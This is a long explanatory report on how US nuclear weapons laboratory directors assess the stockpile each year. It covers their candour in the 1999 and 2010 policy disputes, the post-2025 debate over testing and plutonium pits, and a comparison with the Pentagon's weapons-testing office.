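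| Uncertainty | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Margin divided by uncertainty | 2.5 | About 0.9 |

The estimated output has fallen by only a tenth, but the ratio has fallen by almost two-thirds. At the bottom of its range, the new component would still deliver 9.2 units, which is plenty, while the aged component might deliver only 7.9. The aged component probably still works, but the laboratory can no longer be confident of that.

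The ratio can also help officials decide what to do. The factories could replace the part, which would restore the margin, or scientists could study the aged material to reduce the uncertainty. If they got the uncertainty back down to 0.8, the ratio would rise to 1.25 without any change to the weapon. Laboratory officials told GAO that they meant to use the method to decide where to spend money.

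The method still depends heavily on judgment. In 2003 the heads of the weapons programs at the two design laboratories wrote that the margin must "significantly" exceed the uncertainty, but did not define "significantly". Experts also choose the failure point. If they decided that the aged component in the example needed only 7.5 units, its ratio would rise from 0.9 to about 1.4, even though the component had not changed.

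GAO also found that Los Alamos and Livermore were calculating and combining uncertainties in different ways, so two directors could report different ratios for equally healthy components. Suppose the new component's uncertainty of 0.8 comes from two unrelated sources, of 0.64 and 0.48. Statisticians often square such errors, add the squares and take the square root, which gives 0.8. A more cautious analyst might add the errors directly, which gives 1.12 and lowers the ratio from 2.5 to about 1.8.

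NNSA replied that the laboratories were already using the method effectively and that the auditors had given them too little credit. Two technical reviews that NNSA commissioned strongly supported the method, although one found that people held "differing and sometimes diverging views" of what it was.

A single number can look more objective than it is, but the method probably makes it harder to slant an assessment unnoticed. A scientist who wants a better ratio has to change the failure point, the estimate or the uncertainty, and a reviewer can ask why.

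The Energy Department defines a weapon's reliability as the probability that it produces its intended yield at the target, which is different from the ratio. In the 2005 cycle, Los Alamos and Livermore used margins and uncertainties to support their reliability judgments on the nuclear parts. For the non-nuclear parts, Sandia also relied on statistics. Sandia then combined the results into one figure for each weapon type, which Strategic Command used in war planning.

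### Drafting the technical reports

Each technical report covers one weapon type and addresses whether that weapon needs a nuclear test. In the cycles GAO studied, a report went through three to five drafts, and dozens of scientists and engineers at each laboratory helped write or review it. The other laboratories, the project officers and NNSA also read drafts.

NNSA's comments were supposed to concern accuracy. Its officials also set the technical reports' format and schedule. In the letters that began each cycle, they warned that the reports should not become "advocacy platforms" for particular upgrades, facilities or technologies.

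The warning was reasonable, because the laboratories gain from new facilities and a president who suspects a sales pitch may discount a real problem. But it came from the agency that funds the laboratories, and saying that a laboratory cannot measure something is close to asking for a machine that can. A cautious author might therefore take the warning as advice not to mention shortages at all.

Superiors could also apply pressure through comments on drafts, which the rule against alteration does not cover. GAO described no case in which NNSA had used its comments to soften a finding, but this is weak evidence that it never happened, because the auditors were describing the process, not looking for interference. The number of readers may have been a better protection. An official removing a finding from a late draft would have done so in front of two other laboratories and the military, all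 of whom might have seen the earlier version.

### Red teams without a budget

Each laboratory's red team looked for mistakes in the technical reports while they were being written. Laboratory officials told GAO that nobody constrained the teams' activities. Members could interview employees without telling management in advance, so a junior scientist could voice a doubt without a manager being present or knowing about the meeting. Some members had retired from the laboratories, which officials thought made them more independent.

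However, the teams had no budgets of their own and could not run experiments or gather data. They could only question the people responsible for the technical work and make recommendations to the director. In the example above, a red team could have asked why the experts had put the failure point at 8 units, but it would have needed the director to order the experiment that would settle the matter.

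Los Alamos gave its red team's findings to the director and senior weapons managers, while Livermore and Sandia shared theirs more broadly with their staff. Sharing them broadly seems better because a director must summarize the findings for the President, and leaving something out is riskier when more people know what the team found.

### What the directors made of the evidence

NNSA prescribed the format of the technical reports, but it left the format and organization of the directors' reports "entirely up to each director", apart from the contents that the law requires. A director can therefore start with the most worrying findings. If NNSA designed the form, it would also decide how much space each question got, and it could leave a worrying subject until the last page.

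The directors drew on the technical reports, the red teams' findings and further briefings from their own experts. Laboratory employees who worked at the production plants kept them informed about conditions there. Other staff followed the state of the Nevada test site. The officials who keep the site ready received the directors' lists of high-priority nuclear tests.

The laboratories read the directors' duties narrowly on some points. Officials told GAO that directors had to judge only whether the factories' tools and methods were good enough for the directors to assess the stockpile, not the factories' overall capability. A laboratory's scientific tools could also be "adequate" even if they could not answer every question that might arise. These readings are defensible, but they let a director truthfully write "adequate" while knowing about serious gaps, and a reader in the White House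 would probably take the word to mean more than that.

Starting with the 2006 cycle, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore jointly attended technical briefings from both staffs as a further check, so each could learn about the other laboratory's weapons before writing about their own.

### The commander's second opinion

The commander of Strategic Command relied mainly on the panel of technical advisers, who held a conference of about a week each June. Officials said it was the only time everyone involved met to discuss each weapon at a technical level. The advisers told participants beforehand which topics to cover. For 2006, they asked NNSA how it would deal with shortfalls in surveillance, and the design laboratories about their study of how long plutonium lasts.

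The advisers then told the commander how confident they were in each weapon type and whether it needed a nuclear test. They also pointed out where they disagreed with the laboratories or NNSA. Their report went to both departments, so the laboratories could see the criticism.

The commander's own report showed whether confidence in each weapon type had risen, fallen or stayed the same since the previous year. Asking experts about this change is useful because a gradual loss of confidence might never show up in a series of yearly statements that a weapon is still reliable. The commander also raised issues that more money or new programs could address. NNSA discouraged the laboratories from this kind of advocacy in their technical reports, but it is less suspect from the commander, who is the laboratories' customer and doesn't receive the money.

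The commander relied heavily on the laboratories' work, but Strategic Command also had some evidence of its own. It set the requirements for flight tests, and the results affected how much confidence the commander could express.

The project officers' reports show how the process might have worked without the special rules for directors and the commander. These reports covered the same weapons and used much of the same technical material, but the Air Force or the Navy had to review and approve each one before the Council received it, so a reader could not tell whether a mildly worded sentence reflected the experts' view or the service's.

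### The disagreements of 2005

The directors and the commander finished their reports by mid-October 2005, about six weeks before the legal deadline. The Council then took until the end of February to finish its executive summary and the Secretaries' joint letter. Colonels, Navy captains and their civilian equivalents worked on the text first, followed by a standing committee and then the Council. GAO noted that the participants dealt with "policy concerns" during these reviews.

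Before the two Secretaries signed, the three laboratory directors and senior NNSA officials briefed the Secretary of Energy at length. The Secretary of Defense had no formal briefing and relied on staff to raise any issues. A director could therefore explain a worry in person to one of the two people who would comment on it.

Although many officials had to agree on the 2005 summary, the Council used it to draw attention to two disagreements. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore differed over whether their scientific tools were adequate. The laboratory directors also differed from the commander over the long-term need for nuclear testing. GAO did not say who took which side.

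These disagreements show that the participants were willing to contradict one another in writing, and that the Council did not play down their differences before Congress saw them. Perhaps the Council had little choice, since Congress was going to receive the reports themselves and could have noticed an omission. But both disputes concerned the adequacy of tools or the distant future. Saying that the country may need a nuclear test one day is easier than saying it needs one now, so the 2005 cycle only mildly tested the directors' candor.

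NNSA and laboratory officials doubted that the summary was worth the time. One laboratory official thought it repeated technical information without giving enough context. The congressional staff and the former National Security Council official whom GAO interviewed disagreed, and said they used it to identify issues and compare conclusions from year to year. Their view deserves more weight because they were the readers. The directors choose their own formats, which makes their reports harder to compare, so someone has to collect the conclusions in one place.

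### Why the yearly report is not an alarm

The yearly reports cover a particular period and are slow to reach Congress, so the officials GAO interviewed would have reported an urgent need for a test separately. A new defect found in late October 2005, just after the directors finished writing, would not have appeared in a yearly package to Congress until March 2007, about 17 months later.

A test would rarely be the first response. The laboratories could replace the faulty component, refurbish the weapon or retire some of the affected warheads. The military could also accept an exception to its requirements, for example by no longer expecting the weapon to survive a certain condition. Laboratory and congressional officials said they would consider all these options rigorously before anyone recommended a test.

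Preparing a test could take 18 months or more, according to a defense official, which is longer than an assessment cycle. The yearly reports would therefore eventually record a decision to test, even if they had not prompted it. *Chapter 602* of Title 10 now requires that any urgent report on a defect also go into that year's package, so an administration that ignored the first warning would have to send it to Congress again.

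### How the process has changed since 2005

By 2020 the schedule had become more regular. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles 2020) described three main drafts of each technical report at Los Alamos. The laboratory's own managers reviewed the first in mid-March. The other laboratories, NNSA and the project officers received the second in late April, and the deputy directors read the third in early July. The final reports summarized work that the staff had already done and contained no original calculations or experiments. If an official changed a result in a report, it would therefore no longer match the original work on file.

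The biggest improvement was in outside review. The law allows but does not require NNSA to set up teams from the rival design laboratory, and by 2020 four Livermore teams were assessing the Los Alamos weapons: the B61, W76, W78 and W88. They concentrated on nuclear performance, where it matters most that the red teams cannot do their own work. Shalles wrote that they gave Los Alamos preliminary reports in April and July and briefed its director in August. The director had to sign the letter to the Secretaries by September 30 and so summarized the Livermore teams' conclusions before their final written reports arrived in December.

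NNSA's *Nuclear Stockpile Annual Assessment* logs the process in fiscal year 2020. On December 3, 2019, the Secretary of Energy, the head of NNSA, the three directors and the commander met to discuss the stockpile. The commander had submitted a letter two days before, and the directors' letters had been due in September. This order helps the directors because a Secretary who dislikes an assessment can argue with its author only after a signed version exists.

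The pandemic delayed Strategic Command's conference from June to September 2020, and NNSA took part over a secure network. The directors still signed their letters on September 30.

The letters have grown since the 1990s. According to Mason, several from that decade were unclassified, ran only a few pages, and dealt solely with certification. Later directors also discussed research tools, and then the programs that extend the lives of old weapons. At Los Alamos, the assessment behind the letter is now about 100 pages long, and the laboratory says the people who write it start from a classified archive of tens of millions of records.

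A longer letter gives a director more room to express doubts, but also to report good news. Mason wrote that the letter often covers weapon updates because they are "timely examples of success and advancement", and Sandia's 2025 letter included updates on modernization programs. The President needs to know about weapons that will soon join the stockpile, but the laboratories are reporting on their own projects. If directors use the letter to celebrate progress, it could become more like the "looking-good" exercise that the Foster Panel feared.

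Publicity around the letters carries a similar risk. If directors publicly declare their confidence each fall, as McGill did in 2025, outsiders will notice when one does not. That partly defeats the purpose of keeping the reports secret and could make an unfavorable letter harder to write.

The weapons are also changing. The B61-12, a rebuilt version of an older bomb, entered the yearly assessment in fiscal year 2023. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists seven concurrent warhead modernization programs. It also records that the B61-12 and an updated W88 moved from modernization to routine stockpile work in fiscal year 2026. Assessors must therefore judge a growing number of new parts that were never in a nuclear test, and they need estimates of margin and uncertainty for all of them.

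NNSA, which oversees the laboratories, told senators in April 2026 that it "will no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on producing weapons quickly. This does not change the directors' legal duties, but an assessor who finds a flaw in a newly built weapon may now delay the agency's main goal. That was less often true when the job was to maintain old weapons.

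On May 13, 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the country still did not need to resume explosive testing, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Wright* (2026). He and NNSA head Brandon Williams acknowledged that the President could choose to test for other reasons. The directors can tell the President whether the weapons require a test, but they cannot prevent one that the President wants for political or diplomatic reasons.

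## Disputes that tested the directors' candour

The disagreements of 2005 stayed inside a secret package, and no vote depended on them. The directors have faced harder tests of their candour in public. In 1999 President Clinton needed their support to get the test-ban treaty through the Senate, and in 2010 the Obama administration wanted them to accept a policy that limited what they could build. In October 2025 the president they serve called for nuclear testing to resume.

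### The test-ban hearings of 1999

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty needed 67 votes in the Senate. Republican leaders delayed it for two years, then suddenly offered a vote within two weeks, according to Arms Control Today's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. The White House accepted because the alternative was no vote until the next Congress. On October 7, the Energy Secretary and the three laboratory directors testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee about whether the stewardship program could replace nuclear tests.

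In *Testimony for U.S. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson*, Richardson (1999) asked the Senate to approve the treaty and declared that the program was "working, right now". The directors, who testified at the same hearing as their Secretary, were more cautious. Paul Robinson of Sandia, who had once negotiated with the Soviet Union about nuclear testing, was the most doubtful. In *Statement of C. Paul Robinson*, Robinson (1999) began by saying that directors' testimony was traditionally "never vetted in advance". He called testing the preferred method for any high-technology device and said that giving it up meant living with uncertainty. He expected confidence in the stockpile to decline eventually, though he said nobody could predict how fast.

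Bruce Tarter of Livermore was more hopeful. In *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban*, Tarter (1999) gave a well-supported program an "excellent chance" of success, but added that every year the program had received less money than requested. Ellis (1999), in *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions*, reported that John Browne of Los Alamos said at the hearing he was confident in a "fully supported and sustained program". The committee's chairman, John Warner, then pressed the directors for dates.

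| Witness | Could stewardship replace testing? | When would the laboratories be ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Browne (Los Alamos) | Yes, with full and lasting support | Best placed between 2005 and 2010 |
| Tarter (Livermore) | "Excellent chance", but not a sure thing | Agreed with Browne |
| Robinson (Sandia) | Possibly, but without a guarantee | In 10 to 20 years |

Senator Carl Levin, who supported the treaty, wanted a simpler answer. According to the transcript that senators read into the Congressional Record (1999), he asked whether the directors were "on board". Tarter, trying to stay out of the politics, told him, "It is your job, about the treaty." But all three directors eventually agreed that they could accept stewardship in place of tests if the government kept its promises, including Safeguard F, which provided a way out of the treaty.

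The New York Times then ran a headline saying that experts thought a test ban could impair the safety of nuclear arms. On October 8 the Energy Department published a joint statement in which the directors said that there could never be a guarantee, but that they were confident a fully supported program could maintain the deterrent without tests. Browne had told the committee almost exactly the same thing, so signing the statement didn't change his position. Robinson's position changed more, because his written testimony had said only that the approach "may be possible". Perhaps he thought the newspaper had exaggerated his doubts, or perhaps the department wanted something more helpful from him.

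Both sides in the Senate quoted the directors' testimony. Warner read out their estimates from page 50 of the transcript, and Senator Joseph Biden read out their answers to Levin from page 59. Senator Jeff Sessions, an opponent of the treaty, discounted the directors' favorable answers because "they work for the President". Biden replied that he hoped nobody was suggesting they would change their testimony to suit the administration.

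The senators treated an older document in the same way. Jesse Helms, arguing against the treaty, said that laboratory leaders had found problems that would once have led to a nuclear test. Biden quoted a 1997 letter in which Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, made that point and added that the laboratory had solved the problems by other means and could certify the stockpile. Helms's version was accurate but left out the part that hurt his case. Biden could supply the missing part only because the letter was public.

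On October 13 the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against. Some of the treaty's supporters blamed the directors. Turpen, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a research institute, argued that opponents had collected enough votes before any hearing. That seems right, because the treaty fell 19 votes short and more supportive testimony from the three directors probably would not have won over 19 senators.

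The directors were candid when it probably changed little. Robinson even criticized the administration for how it had used his name, testifying that any statement implying his unconditional support for the treaty was "incomplete and misleading". The protection clause covered him because he said this to a Senate committee, but it would not have covered a newspaper interview.

Robinson seems to have suffered no obvious penalty. He was Sandia's director from 1995 to 2005 (Robinson, 2008, *Statement of Ambassador C. Paul Robinson*), so he kept the job for about six years after the hearing. In *Richardson Statement on Nuclear Stockpile Stewardship Program* (1999), issued the day after the vote, the Secretary ordered an internal review of the program, a mild response to an embarrassing week. But Robinson also had powerful protectors in the Senate majority, which liked what he had said, and the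 administration that might have resented it left office 15 months later.

Robinson told the committee that in August 1995 the White House and the directors had agreed to share any dissenting reports on the stockpile with Congress. He asked Congress to put that agreement into law because he thought it vital for Congress to be fully informed about the condition of the weapons. The 2002 Act went further and required the President to forward every yearly report.

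### Extending or replacing old warheads

The laboratories can keep an old warhead in service by refurbishing it with nearly identical parts, reusing nuclear components from surplus warheads, or replacing components with new designs. Replacement gives weapon designers the most interesting work. It also looks most like building a new weapon, which was awkward for President Obama, who had called for a world without nuclear weapons.

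In 2009 a House subcommittee asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, for a study. JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009) found no evidence that aging and earlier repairs had put the warheads' certification at greater risk. It concluded that existing methods could extend the warheads' lives for decades "with no anticipated loss in confidence". Kristensen and Oelrich (2009), in *JASON and Replacement Warheads*, called this an unambiguous rejection of claims by NNSA, the laboratories, the defense secretary and Strategic Command that some or all of the weapons needed replacing.

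The study soon became part of the argument over the test ban. One official told Arms Control Today, for its article *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades*, that skeptics of the ban now had to explain why the country should keep planning for tests. Representative Michael Turner, the senior Republican on the House subcommittee, disagreed with that reading and wrote to the three directors in December to ask for their views.

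The laboratory directors replied to the JASON study in January 2010. Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos generally agreed with JASON but said people had misinterpreted some findings, according to Lugo's *Lab Chiefs Question JASON Study Summary*. George Miller of Livermore thought the published findings, without the secret full report, understated "the challenges and risks" of keeping the weapons reliable.

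Sandia's director made the most specific objection. He wrote that JASON had studied the nuclear explosive package but had stated its findings as if they covered the whole warhead (Hunter, 2010). Non-nuclear parts age differently, and industry stops making the technology they use. He did not believe that the stockpile could last for decades more without modern replacements. JASON's summary had defined "warhead" to include the non-nuclear components, so if Hunter was right, the summary would have misled readers about what the findings covered. Hunter also had an interest in the answer, because Sandia designs those components.

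Hunter also pointed out that a weapon can stay certified because someone has lowered the standard, since certification implies that the weapon meets specified requirements. JASON had noted that the military had changed its requirements for some warheads to keep them certified. It attributed these changes to a better understanding of how the weapons had always performed, not to aging. Hunter thought that relaxing requirements was not a sustainable way to maintain the stockpile.

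All three directors agreed with JASON that the government needed to revise its surveillance program. Hunter warned a member of the opposition party, in an unclassified letter copied to the head of NNSA, that shortages of money for surveillance endangered the annual assessment. Directors must now include obstacles of this kind in their yearly reports.

The directors could not control what happened to their letters. Turner released them on March 25, less than two weeks before the administration published its Nuclear Posture Review, which set its nuclear weapons policy. In *Labs Strike Back at Efforts to Halt Nuclear Warhead Innovation* (2010), the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group, accused the Los Alamos and Livermore directors of lobbying for policies that would bring them more funding. The timing made the letters look like an attack on the review, although the directors had written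 them two months earlier in answer to a question.

The Nuclear Posture Review gave "strong preference" to refurbishment and reuse. The laboratories could study replacement, but engineers could develop a replacement only if nothing else would work and the President and Congress approved. Three days later, Miller, Anastasio and Hunter endorsed the approach in *Tri-Lab directors' statement on the Nuclear Posture Review*, saying it gave them the "necessary technical flexibility" and carried "an acceptable level of risk".

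In a May letter to the two Secretaries, ten former directors called the restrictions unnecessary and predicted that they would stifle creative thinking at the laboratories. *Lab directors assure Congress that warhead program will work* (Kramer, 2010) lists Robinson, Browne and Hecker among the signers. In July the sitting directors defended the policy to senators. Anastasio would have preferred no restrictions but called the flexibility "adequate". Miller shared his predecessors' concerns but described the policy as "workable".

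There are at least two possible explanations for the disagreement between the former and sitting directors. One is that retirement had freed the former directors from the government's displeasure, so they could say what the sitting ones could not. Miller's answer fits that explanation quite well. The other is that the sitting directors honestly considered the policy workable. D'Agostino, who then ran NNSA, quoted the administration's assurance to Congress that directors would study every option and recommend one "based solely on their best technical assessments". If the directors believed this, the policy limited what the government might build but not what they could advise. Roy Schwitters, the physicist who had led the JASON study, had no laboratory to protect and also told the senators that he disagreed with the former directors.

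By this time the directors' approval was also useful to the administration in persuading the Senate to ratify New START, a treaty with Russia that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Some senators wanted to know that the remaining weapons would get enough money. The administration had requested $7 billion for NNSA's weapons work in fiscal year 2011, almost 10 percent more than the year before. Anastasio (2010), in *Testimony of Dr. Michael R. Anastasio*, welcomed this as a first step but worried that later governments would not sustain it. He warned that uncertainties could exceed the small performance margins of many weapons, so that almost every type would need some form of life extension within 25 years.

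In November the administration updated its spending plan and raised its request for fiscal year 2012 by $600 million. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the directors wrote to the leaders of the Foreign Relations Committee that they were "very pleased" and that the proposed budgets would sustain the stockpile under the treaty with "adequate confidence and acceptable risk". As in 1999, people on different sides quoted the directors. On December 22, the day the Senate approved the treaty, a senator cited another passage from a directors' letter, about the need for "sustained attention", to argue that nobody could yet predict what modernization would cost (Congressional Record, 2010).

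### Testing and plutonium since October 2025

The latest dispute reverses the situation of 1999, when the administration wanted the directors to say that the country could manage without nuclear tests. President Trump called for testing in October 2025, and a finding that the weapons needed it would have helped his administration's case.

Vice President JD Vance defended the call on technical grounds. In a recording that Lewis and Stein played on their podcast, he said that "sometimes you've got to test" the arsenal to make sure it works, and added that the government already knew it did. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called resuming testing a responsible way to have a credible deterrent. Neither said whether he meant nuclear explosions. If they meant explosions, they were discussing the question that each laboratory director must answer in writing every year.

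The President's announcement cannot have influenced at least one of the 2025 letters, because Laura McGill had signed Sandia's in September. This is an advantage of a fixed yearly schedule, because the experts may have already committed themselves by the time a president makes a demand in October.

The 2026 reports are the first that the directors prepared entirely after the President's call. They were due on December 1, 2026, and Congress may not receive them until March 15, 2027. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in May that the country did not need explosive tests, as one would expect if the directors had advised him that way. But his public remark is a poor substitute for the directors' letters, which may contain reservations he did not mention.

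Each warhead contains a pit, a plutonium core about the size of a baseball. If pits deteriorated quickly, the government would have a stronger case for making new ones and perhaps for testing. At Congress's request, JASON (2026) examined the research on how long pits last. It defined a pit's lifetime as ending when aging causes an unacceptable loss of margin in the weapon's performance, a point that differs between weapons.

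Liang (2026) reports in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* that the JASON panel concluded pits were "aging slowly" and that the changes did not call present performance into question. The panel still encouraged NNSA to develop the capability to produce pits in case of later problems. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, accused NNSA of cutting corners on safety to solve a problem that "elite scientists say doesn't exist". That goes a little further than JASON did. The panel found no current problem but supported preparing for a future one, which could justify building a factory but not rushing the work.

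Los Alamos has a particular stake here because it both studies how plutonium ages and makes pits. In his 2010 testimony, Anastasio listed both activities among his laboratory's successes and said the research on aging, which Livermore shared, had helped the government estimate how much production capacity it needed. A Los Alamos director who reports that pits are aging badly is also giving the government a reason to order more pits from the laboratory. This makes an outside panel especially valuable, but JASON's summary was marked as restricted to NNSA and its contractors, and the wider public could not read it for months.

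### Budgets, fees and self-interest

Critics can point out that the directors attached requests for money to their technical judgments in both 1999 and 2010, and sounded more positive when the money arrived. Arms Control Association's *National Lab Directors Respond to JASON Report* argued that the large budget increase of 2010 should remove any doubt that the laboratories could afford to deal with the risks their directors described. The association saw an institutional motive in the directors' January letters, though it thought the letters did not contradict JASON's main finding.

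The directors also have to please the companies that run their laboratories. Anastasio was both director of Los Alamos and president of Los Alamos National Security, the company that ran it. The company's *Annual Report 2010* listed his testimony on New START among the year's achievements because it had "focused the nation's attention" on the importance of the laboratory's work. The government pays such companies a fee, part of which depends on how NNSA rates the laboratory's performance, so a company has a financial reason not to annoy the agency that its director may need to criticize.

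The budget and the fee can give a director opposing incentives, though people often treat them as a single conflict of interest. A laboratory has a budgetary incentive to find problems, but a contractor that wants a good rating may prefer not to embarrass NNSA with them.

The most serious accusation is that the directors supported the test ban in exchange for government concessions. Robinson's account partly supports this. He told the Senate that in 1995 the White House had asked the directors, "What would it take to get you on-board?" and had then offered one concession after another until it had the six safeguards. Two of these committed the government to funding the stewardship program and maintaining modern laboratories.

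Turpen called the idea of such a bargain a myth and argued that a bargain would make the whole certification process worthless. This explains why the accusation matters but doesn't refute it. The directors' demands are a better defense. Robinson said Safeguard F was the most important concession "by far", and it brought the laboratories no money. It protected the country if stewardship failed and obliged future directors to admit the failure. Somebody who only wanted a budget would have had little reason to insist on it.

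The directors' later satisfaction with their funding doesn't settle whether they were candid either. If a director honestly believes that the laboratory cannot inspect enough weapons, he or she ought to be more confident when the government pays for more inspections, but a self-interested director would behave the same way. Telling the two apart requires a case where the honest answer went against the laboratory's interests. The directors' first four yearly letters, from 1996 to 1999, may be such a case. In all four, the directors reported no need for a nuclear test, though weapon designers would presumably have enjoyed running one. But a return to testing might also have taken money from the new computers and machines that the laboratories were building.

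Defenders of the system do not have to assume that directors are selfless. Each director signs by name, so an exaggerated claim can damage a scientific reputation. Livermore's experts review the work of Los Alamos and would be glad to find a mistake. Outside panels can also rebut a claim that all the laboratories share, as JASON did with the claim that replacement warheads were needed. According to Arms Control Wonk (2010), Senator Dianne Feinstein used the JASON study to challenge the head of NNSA on this subject at a March 2010 hearing and put the study's summary into the record.

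These checks work less well when the laboratories share an interest. Livermore has good reason to dispute a bad calculation about a Los Alamos warhead, but no reason to dispute a claim that all three laboratories need more money. When the directors issued joint statements in 1999 and 2010, only outsiders were left to object, and those without clearances had to argue from summaries that the directors said were misleading without the secret report.

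### What the secrecy hides

Outsiders know about these disputes only from testimony, unclassified letters and press statements. The yearly reports are secret, so nobody outside the government can check whether the directors were as candid in them as they were in public. Robinson's laboratory thoroughly examined every weapon, but he told the Senate that his certification letter was "somewhat less than a full report" of that work, since its purpose was to say whether any problem required a test.

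Outsiders also cannot know whether a Secretary has ever used the attached comments to dismiss a director's grave doubt, or whether anyone has persuaded a director to soften a draft. There is no publicly known reprisal against a director over a yearly report. That may be because the law deters reprisals, or equally because no director has yet written something that a president badly wanted to suppress. As far as the public can tell, no director has said that a warhead needs a nuclear test, the answer that would have caused the most trouble for every administration from Clinton's to Biden's.

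### The dismissal of James Doyle

The best-documented complaint of retaliation at a weapons laboratory concerns James Doyle, a political scientist rather than a director. He had worked at Los Alamos for 17 years, mostly on ways to verify reductions in nuclear weapons. In February 2013 the journal *Survival* published his article calling nuclear deterrence a myth and arguing for abolishing nuclear weapons. He had written it in his own time. The rules did not require a review, but he had submitted it to the laboratory's classification staff, who cleared it. The Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons lab employee fired after publishing scathing critique* (2014) describes the case in detail.

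Within a week of publication, security officers told Doyle that the article contained secrets. Three trained reviewers found none, but the laboratory's chief classification officer overruled them. Officials then ordered Doyle to bring in his home computer so they could delete his drafts. He at first refused, and they suspended his security clearance for a month. They later withdrew his access to intelligence on foreign nuclear programs. On July 8, 2014, a day after the Center for Public Integrity asked NNSA about the dispute, Los Alamos dismissed him.

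Doyle said the laboratory told him his job was being cut in a program of layoffs. He believed it was punishing him for his views. A former adviser to Vice President Biden said it looked as if Los Alamos had fired Doyle for supporting President Obama's policy of seeking a world without nuclear weapons.

The laboratory's case is stronger than the timing suggests. An internal review found that the rules were unclear and that both Doyle and the officials who thought the article was classified had acted in good faith. It also found "no evidence of infringement of intellectual freedom". The Energy Department's classification director considered the decision reasonable, and the State Department's classification office agreed that the article contained classified information. Doyle's superior, Scott Gibbs, said that withdrawing Doyle's intelligence access was routine because Doyle was not working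 on a project that needed it.

None of this explains the timing of the layoff, and the review took place before the dismissal. Retaliation remains plausible but unproven. Doyle's whistleblower claim over his earlier treatment also failed. An Energy Department official ruled that a "debatable assertion" about classification did not disclose a substantial violation of the law. Doyle's lawyer pointed out that Doyle could have appealed if the laboratory had revoked his intelligence access, but that it had instead stopped sponsoring the access, which left nothing to appeal.

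The protection clause could not have helped Doyle, who was not a director and was not giving Congress a technical judgment. But his case could have affected the directors' reports, because a Los Alamos engineer who watched it might reasonably have become more careful about writing down an unwelcome opinion, even in an internal memo about a warhead.

Part of the pressure on Doyle may have come from Congress. Gibbs said a weapons scientist at the laboratory had complained about the article, and someone on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee had also raised concerns that it might contain secrets. The laboratory refused to tell Doyle who that was, and a spokesman for the committee's Republican staff would neither confirm nor deny that anyone had complained. A few weeks earlier, the same defense act had widened the protection clause and ordered a new plutonium factory built at Los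 Alamos. The committee had wanted the directors' unfiltered opinions, but some of its members also wanted the factory, and Doyle's article questioned the need for the weapons that factory would supply.

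## The Pentagon's weapons tester and Medicare's chief actuary

The laboratory directors' reports are secret, so outsiders cannot judge from them how well the stockpile law protects the directors. Outsiders can learn more from disputes involving two other officials whose technical findings Congress wanted to receive directly, because those disputes took place largely in public. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports every year on whether new weapons work. In 2025 the defense secretary cut most of the director's staff. Medicare's chief actuary estimates the cost of the government's health insurance for older and disabled people. In 2003, the actuary reported, his superior threatened to fire him if he gave Congress his figures.

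### What the testing director must tell Congress

Congress created the testing office, usually called DOT&E, in 1983. Congress acted after scandals over weapons testing, including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The armed services still run most of the tests. DOT&E reviews their plans, sends observers and judges whether ordinary troops could rely on the weapon in combat. It cannot block a weapon that fails, so its influence depends on who reads its reports.

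PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces the current law, 10 U.S.C. 139. On paper, that law is more favorable to the testing director than the stockpile law is to a laboratory director.

| | Testing director | Laboratory director |
|---|---|---|
| Route to Congress | Sends the yearly report to Congress and the Secretary of Defense at the same time | Reports through the Secretaries and the President |
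| Unclassified version | Required | None |
| Superiors' comments | The armed services' comments go in an appendix, and the director can publish without them if they are late | The Secretaries and the President may add comments |
| Dismissal | The President may dismiss the director but must give Congress the reasons | No stated limits on dismissal and no duty to explain it |
| Views on money | The report may discuss funding for testing | The protection clause has an exception for the budget process |
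| Resources | The director "shall have sufficient professional staff" | No similar promise |

The testing director may also see any Defense Department record that the director considers necessary, and must answer requests for information from any committee of Congress. In the 1980s the law had its own version of the unaltered-transmission rule, which required reports on major weapons to reach Congress with "precisely the same content" as the Secretary's copy, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10*. Congress removed those words from this section in 1989, but they would add little to the yearly report, because the director sends it directly to Congress.

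The promise of sufficient staff was already law before 2025. It did not say how many people would be sufficient, or who would decide.

### The order of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) also put its senior executives on leave, ended all contractor support within seven days and appointed Carroll Quade acting director. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year.

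Published counts of the earlier staff differ. A defense official counted 94 people, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counted 126 authorized civilian positions, including vacant ones. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of these were filled.

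| | Before the order | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian positions | 126 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Weapons programs on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal year 2024 | 173 in fiscal year 2025 |
| Programs per civilian position | 2.1 | 3.8, using the January 2026 staff |

The last row understates the loss because the office had also relied on 100 to 200 contract staff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. Many came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that also stored the office's test data.

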